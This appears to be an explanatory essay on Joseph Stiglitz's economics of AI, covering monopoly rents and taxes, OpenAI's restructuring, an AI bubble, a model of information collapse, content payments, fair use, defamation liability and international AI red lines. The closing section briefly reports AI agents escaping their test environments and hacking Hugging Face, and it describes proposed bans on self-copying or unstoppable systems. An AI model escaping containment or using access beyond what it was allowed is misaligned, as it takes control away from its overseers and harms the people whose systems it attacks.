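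Monopoly rents, and taxes on them, also affect wealth through share prices. If investors expect the $100 of rent to continue for ever and discount the future at 5% a year, it adds $2,000 to the value of the company. The tax cuts that to $1,400. Today's shareholders bear the loss, while future buyers pay less for the shares and earn a normal return. Columbia Business School lists a July 2025 paper on this subject by Stiglitz, Ignacio González and Juan Montecino, *Equity prices, market power, and optimal corporate tax policy*. Savers who buy shares made expensive by monopoly rents have less left to put into new equipment, so a tax that lowers share prices may free money for productive investment. This effect would be weaker in a country that can easily borrow from abroad.

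Taxing AI rents is difficult because they are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a model that has a one in four chance of earning $500 million and otherwise earns nothing. The average return is $125 million, so the investment is worth making. A 40% tax on the $400 million profit leaves a successful lab with $340 million and reduces the average return to $85 million, less than the lab spent, so it would not invest. If the government also refunded 40% of failed labs' losses, the average return would be $115 million and the investment would go ahead. A tax on AI rents therefore needs generous relief for losses, which would be expensive if many labs failed at once.

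Calls for new taxes have since broadened. In an article listed by Social Europe, Stiglitz and the economist Jayati Ghosh argue for taxing extreme wealth and multinational companies. Nobel laureates in economics supported Proposition 40, a California tax on billionaires, in a September 2026 letter listed by Columbia. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on AI itself in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), from her office. A general tax on AI would fall on useful applications as well as on rents, so it differs from a tax on rents.

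### The OpenAI letter

Stiglitz has also tried to influence who controls OpenAI, a leading AI company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profits above a cap on investors' returns. The company later proposed to end the nonprofit's control and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

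In *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley, Gandhi, Whitmer and colleagues (2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. Stiglitz was one of more than 30 signatories. They wanted the two officials to demand an explanation from OpenAI, preserve the cap on profits and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and money for other good causes would not serve that purpose.

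The cap works like a 100% tax on profits above a very high threshold. Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion was reportedly capped at 100 times the investment, so the nonprofit would have received nothing from that stake until Microsoft had collected $100 billion. OpenAI said the structure made it harder to attract money and staff. The economist Luigi Zingales, who also signed, replied in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* that so high a cap hardly limits fundraising. But according to Obsolete, OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since the previous October, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the restructuring did not go through.

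The signatories got part of what they wanted in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October, after both attorneys general had secured conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new corporation's directors and received about 26% of it. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The public kept a form of oversight but lost its exclusive claim on profits above the old cap, the change most closely related to Stiglitz's argument about rents.

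The letter's signatories wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping that promise would leave one fewer competitor when market power mattered most, so the letter was not an argument for competition.

### A bubble that competition could burst

In 2026 Stiglitz began to warn of the opposite problem, that there might be too much competition for AI firms to make a profit. He told Gioino in March that investors were assuming both that AI would succeed technically and competition would be limited. If the technology succeeded but competition was strong, he said, "profits will be driven down to zero". He already saw fierce competition among American and Chinese firms.

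Suppose AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and, if it succeeds, a 50% chance of facing limited competition. Investors then have a 40% chance of the large profits they hope for. If a company would be worth $100 billion with those profits and nothing without them, a fair price today is $40 billion. A price of $90 billion would be a bubble. But investors who paid $40 billion could still lose it all on a reasonable bet, so a crash alone would not prove Stiglitz right.

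In *Stiglitz yapay zekâ balonu için uyardı servet birkaç elde toplanabilir*, published in the Turkish newspaper Dünya on 12 September 2026, Oral (2026) reported Stiglitz's warnings that wealth could collect in a few hands and that disappointing profits could bring losses, unemployment and greater inequality. The Financial Times published his "progressive AI agenda" the same day. In November, Hindustan Times reported that he had named investors' expected returns as one of two main challenges arising from the AI boom.

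By December he thought it very likely that the bubble would burst. He told 肥田 that spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure had accounted for between a third and a half of US growth in 2025. If that estimate does not subtract imports, the true contribution is smaller, because chips made abroad add nothing to American output. He also feared that governments with large debts would hesitate to spend enough to restore full employment, and that the public would have to pay for power stations built to supply data centres that later failed.

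Other economists are less sure. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly. Paul Krugman said he was surprisingly uncertain.

### Whether both warnings can hold

One layer of the AI industry can earn lasting monopoly rents while another earns no profits, though the same firms cannot do both in the same market at once. In 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, while Nvidia had almost no competition in chips. Investors' money was passing through the labs to Nvidia. If investors stop covering the labs' losses, the labs will buy fewer chips and Nvidia's profits will fall.

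The two warnings make more sense as successive stages. Korinek and Vipra write that many online platforms competed at a loss for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly rents. AI could go the same way. A crash would bankrupt the weaker labs and let the richest companies buy their chips and hire their staff cheaply. Stiglitz's comparison with the 1990s supports this sequence, since today's technology giants rose despite the dotcom crash.

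Whether the survivors could then raise prices depends on how easily others could enter. In 2024 a rich newcomer could catch up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. Open models also limit prices, because customers will not pay much for something they can download free. But somebody has to pay to train new ones. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising, and it might stop if that no longer suited its business. Free models therefore hold down the price of what they can already do, but companies could still charge high prices for what only the best models can do.

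OpenAI and Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, but prices were falling fast, so their large share did not give them much power over prices. Investors still expected large profits. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $300 billion by April 2025, while its rivals were offering models of similar quality. Stiglitz considers this combination of high expected profits and competition a bubble.

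His remedies would make that bubble more likely to burst. Stronger competition law lowers the profits that investors expect, so a government that followed his advice on market power would also need his programme of public investment and retraining ready before share prices fell. Prices may already have begun to fall. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) described a plunge in AI-related shares in November as "a good beginning". But share prices can fall because investors expect more competition or because they lose faith in the technology, and only the first would support Stiglitz's account. If a lab raised its prices and kept its customers while a free model of similar quality was available, that would be clearer evidence of market power.

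## Payment for information, legal liability and the pace of AI development

AI firms use the work of journalists, researchers and other writers to train their models, which also summarise that work, but most of these writers receive nothing for it. Stiglitz argues that this could leave society worse informed, even if AI makes information easier to find.

A newspaper might spend months on an investigation. The story attracts readers, and advertisers pay to reach them. If a chatbot repeats the findings, fewer people visit the newspaper's site, and the next investigation is harder to fund. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) distinguish this "theft effect" from a "competitive effect", in which a platform draws readers away with something else, such as their friends' photos. Making AI firms pay for content would address only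 the theft effect.

Stiglitz was blunter in an interview with Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade*, saying that AI is "basically stealing information from legacy media". Some AI companies do pay. OpenAI, for example, has a deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. Courts are also still deciding whether unpaid use is theft. But his economic argument doesn't depend on their answer, because even legal use can take away the income that pays for reporting.

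The loss of newspapers would also make AI's answers worse, because they depend on newspaper reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) argue in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* that AI could cause this loss by keeping readers away from the original sources, even if it isn't good enough to do their work. They think people are still better than AI at investigative research, but that this advantage might narrow. If AI could gather new information reliably, the supply of reliable information would fall less if newspapers closed.

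### The model

Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia, put the argument into a model in which producers of news earn money only from visits. The stock of true information, Q, grows as producers add to it and shrinks as it goes out of date:

dQ/dt = I − δQ

I = [(1 − λ)v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Stock of true information in society | Found by solving the formula |
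| I | Flow of new true information | Found by solving the formula |
| δ | Rate at which information goes out of date | 0.75 |
| λ | Share of attention that AI and other intermediaries take from producers | 0.2, then 0.4 |
| v | Value of new information to consumers | v/c = Q³e^(−0.6Q) |
| c | Cost of producing new information | v/c = Q³e^(−0.6Q) |
| ε | How steeply costs rise with output (above 1) | 1.5 |
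| σ | How strongly consumers' time responds to more news (between 0 and 1) | 0.5 |
| γ | How efficiently people process and pass on information | 1 |

The ratio of the value of new knowledge to its cost, v/c, first rises and then falls as the stock of knowledge grows. It is low at first because research is expensive when people have little to build on, and low again later because one more fact is worth little when they already know a great deal.

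With these values, ε − σ equals 1, so the exponent drops out. The stock stops changing when new information just replaces what has gone out of date:

(1 − λ)Q³e^(−0.6Q) = 0.75Q

If intermediaries take 20% of attention, the stock of information settles at about 6.2. If they take 40%, it settles at about 5.0. That increase cuts producers' visits by a quarter (from 0.8 to 0.6) and society's information by about a fifth. Above about 50%, the stock cannot sustain itself and falls to zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. The stock and threshold figures come from the formula, using the values they chose for their graphs. They illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates for any real country.

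A temporary shock, such as a few years in which many newspapers close, could also do permanent damage, even if readers later came back. When λ is 0.2, a stock of knowledge that drops below about 1.5 keeps falling to zero, because too little remains to make new research affordable. When λ is 0.4, that threshold rises to about 2.1.

The collapse depends on the model leaving out subscriptions, public broadcasters, universities and donors, any of which could keep some information flowing after advertising income had gone. The model also leaves out the incentive to protect a reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which worry about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted sources.

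### Why better AI could make matters worse

People currently have a reason to check the original source because AI makes mistakes. As AI becomes more accurate, people check less, λ rises and producers earn less, which can reduce the supply of the information AI needs.

A rise in γ, the efficiency with which people use information, makes research cheaper, but it also makes news less valuable to whoever has it first, because everyone else soon has it too. Stiglitz and the economist Sanford Grossman found the same problem in financial markets in 1980. If share prices already reflected everything that anyone knew, nobody would pay to find out more. As γ rises in the model, people may at first be better informed because each can reach more of the stock of information, and then worse informed as the stock shrinks. For example, someone who can reach 40% more of a stock that has shrunk by a third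 ends up with about 7% less information.

Competition between AI firms could add to the problem. A monopolist would have a reason to leave producers enough visitors to stay in business, since it would need their work later. A firm with many rivals gains little by holding back, because the others would take the visitors anyway. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave this for further research, but stronger competition law, which Stiglitz also wants, might therefore need to be combined with payment for content.

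The model also covers lies. Let ω be the share of consumers who can recognise a lie, and θ the cost of producing a lie as a fraction of the cost of producing the truth. In the simplest version, the share of lies in new information is:

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

If the quantity in square brackets is above 1, producers publish only the truth. Otherwise they publish both truth and lies. A lie costs less than the truth but attracts only the people who cannot recognise it. As lies get cheaper, producers switch to them until the truth is scarce enough that the attention of informed readers makes up for its higher cost.

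With σ at 0.5 and 60% of consumers able to spot lies, there are no lies when a lie costs 40% as much as the truth. At 30%, lies make up 59% of new information, and at 20% they make up 86%. But if AI tools also raised the share of consumers who can spot lies to 70%, there would again be no lies at a relative cost of 30%. These numbers are also hypothetical, and such large swings are a reason to be cautious about forecasting from the formula.

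Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly sure that AI makes lies cheaper to produce relative to the truth. They presume that it also makes lies harder to recognise, but call that an open question. Stiglitz told Gioino that today's AI cannot give one good vaccine trial more weight than many posts by opponents of vaccines. That example is weak, because developers filter their training data and the main chatbots do answer that vaccines work. It would be harder for a chatbot to judge a new local story that nobody had yet reported on reliably.

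### Readers lost and gained

*Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"* (2025), by Wei Li, an economist at the University of British Columbia, comments on the model. Li points out that without calibrated simulations, it is unclear how large the effects are or which matter most. Services that collect news can also bring publishers readers who would never have found them, and Li asks for the threshold at which publishers gain more readers than they lose. Science may be less exposed than news because grants and patents pay for much of it.

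In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear with its search results. The cleanest measurement of their effect on traffic so far is in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French as Google rolled the summaries out. It finds that the summaries modestly reduced search traffic to the English versions, by about 5%. The paper's first version put the loss at about 15%, a figure that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) repeats. Wikipedia relies on donations and volunteers, so a lost visit harms it less than it harms a newspaper.

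News publishers report much bigger losses. Google Search sent them 40% less traffic than a year earlier, though their direct traffic grew (Southern, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, 2026). The publisher Ziff Davis reported a fall of about 37% (Southern, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, 2026). US visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, 2026), but that comparison exaggerates the trend because it starts in the month of a presidential election.

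Chatbots do not seem to send many readers back. Jarboe (2026) reports in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* that 95% of the clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites.

AI is not the only cause of publishers' falling traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that publishers were already losing direct visits before May 2024, while search traffic held steady. Search traffic began to fall only after that, which fits Stiglitz's account, but Google changed its ranking system in August 2024. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause and that the problem lies partly with audiences.

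A percentage fall in search traffic also overstates the fall in total readership. A publisher that gets 20% of its page views from search and loses 40% of those views loses 8% of its total page views. Search supplied only 12% of North American publishers' page views by autumn 2026 (Southern, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, 2026). Traffic is also only the first half of Stiglitz's claim, and none of these figures measures whether publishers now produce less reliable reporting, which the model predicts.

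### Paying for content

Stiglitz told Columbia Business School that AI companies claim a right to take everyone else's intellectual property but deny others the right to take theirs. He wants them to compensate the legacy media, and wants governments to enforce intellectual property law or rewrite it to require this.

The model gives a rough idea of how much payment would help. If intermediaries took 60% of attention, producers would keep 40%, which is below the 50% they need to avoid collapse. Royalties worth a sixth of the income from the lost attention would bring them up to 50%. Restoring the 80% they kept when intermediaries took only 20% would require royalties worth two-thirds of that income. This calculation again uses the illustrative values, and it assumes that an AI firm earns as much from a minute of attention as a newspaper does.

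Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which all content is truthful and AI answers are accurate. Lost visits cost publishers money and deprive search engines of evidence about which sources are good. Ordinary search then gets worse, so people rely on AI even more. Chan proposes royalties that replace lost visitors and extra compensation for certain key topics.

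Both models imply that the timing of payments matters. Payment for copying old archives rewards work that publishers have already done. Payments encourage new investigations only if publishers expect to earn something from them, so AI firms have to keep paying as they use new material.

Making platforms pay for news can backfire. When Canada required it, Meta stopped showing news on Facebook and Instagram there, and publishers lost readers as well as the money. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that Google is now testing licences and payments, but small publishers have little bargaining power in such deals. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet would therefore also tax digital companies to support good journalism, and have independent institutions distribute the money so that politicians cannot use it to reward friendly newspapers.

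### Fair use

AI companies' main legal defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The companies argue that training turns the works into something new and does not replace them.

Two federal judges in California accepted versions of this defence in June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market, but he thought such copying would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works. His reasoning is close to Stiglitz's, because he considered how copying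 would affect the incentive to write. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected fair use for ROSS Intelligence, which had copied summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, The Rio Times reported in November.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that fair use was not designed to protect the information ecosystem, and that courts may be doing harm by extending it naively. However, winning in court would not give publishers everything they need, because copyright protects the way a journalist writes a story but not the facts in it. A chatbot that reports those facts in different words may owe publishers nothing. Protecting the facts would require a new right, which could stop other newspapers, historians or ordinary citizens from repeating the news.

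In his Peking slides, Stiglitz warned that AI will make it easy to detect when a combination of words or notes has been used before, even if nobody stole it. A songwriter who happened to repeat an old tune could then face a claim. Stiglitz concluded that badly designed intellectual property rights might stifle innovation and creativity. Payments from a public fund would avoid that risk, because the government could reward reporting without giving anyone ownership of the news.

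### Liability for false statements

Stiglitz wants to make reliable information more profitable and lies more expensive. He argues that Section 230 freed online platforms from accountability, that governments should restore that accountability, and that it should also apply to AI. AI can also attribute statements to people who never made them, and in his view "algorithmic defamation is still defamation".

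Section 230 covers only what other people post. A chatbot generates its own sentences, so the law may not protect its developer. But repealing the law would not ensure that victims win. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could show no damage. The court decided the case under ordinary defamation law, so repealing Section 230 would not have helped him.

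In the model, liability works by raising θ, the cost of a false article relative to an honest one. If an honest article costs $10 and a false one $3, a law that adds $2 to the cost of the false one raises θ from 0.3 to 0.5. But if powerful people also use the law to threaten honest reporters, and this raises the cost of an honest article to $20, θ falls to 0.25 and lies are relatively cheaper than before the law. Stiglitz lists the abuse of libel laws among the limits of the legal system and calls the right balance extraordinarily difficult to find. He also suggests slowing the spread of dangerous posts until others have time to answer them, which restricts speech less than a ban.

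Stiglitz thinks the EU's Digital Services Act will "almost surely" need strengthening. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including disinformation. Critics in the United States call this censorship. He replies that people should worry more about a private firm with market power deciding what they see, because "algorithmic editing is still editing". The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, so it did not test how far the EU can go against false statements.

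### What slowing down would cost

Rules on payment and liability would probably slow AI down. Stiglitz told his Peking audience that he suspected society would lose little by that. He saw limited benefit in raising living standards a little faster, except in some areas of medicine. But the harms may depend on how fast AI develops, because workers need time to change occupations and governments need time to write rules.

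Whether slowing AI development is worthwhile depends largely on whether the harms it prevents would last. If AI will eventually make a country 10% richer, a two-year delay costs it 20% of one year's income. If the delay prevented a permanent loss of 1% of income a year, it would take 20 years to make up for that cost. If the harm would have passed in five years, the delay would cost more than it saved. The tipping point in Stiglitz's model is a reason to expect lasting harm to information, but nobody has shown that it exists. His exception for medicine also matters, because delaying a treatment can itself do lasting harm if patients die waiting for it.

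A country that slowed down alone might still suffer from AI developed elsewhere, so a slower pace would work better with international agreement.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 Stiglitz was among more than 200 prominent signatories of an appeal urging governments to reach an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The red lines would prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI everywhere, a narrower aim than slowing AI in general.

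The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives examples of possible prohibitions, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or on building systems that can copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down, but the signatories did not commit to any particular ones. The appeal warns of mass unemployment and disinformation, which Stiglitz had long written about, and of people losing control of AI, which he had left out of his Peking talk. The organisers hoped for less by the end of 2026 than the deadline suggests, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching talks on a treaty.

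Governments took AI safety much more seriously in 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to a UN scientific panel (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

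The United States and China did not sign the September statement. President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Days later the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could help them handle an accident, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

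On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. They promised common evaluation methods and committed developers to mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training. The shutdown commitment resembles one of the campaign's examples, but the declaration does not list any prohibitions. Later that month, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, another of the examples, ended with an agreement to extend them for two more years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

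By early December, governments had not reached the agreement Stiglitz and the other signatories wanted. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet his deadline, the framework could arrive almost a year after the date in the appeal.
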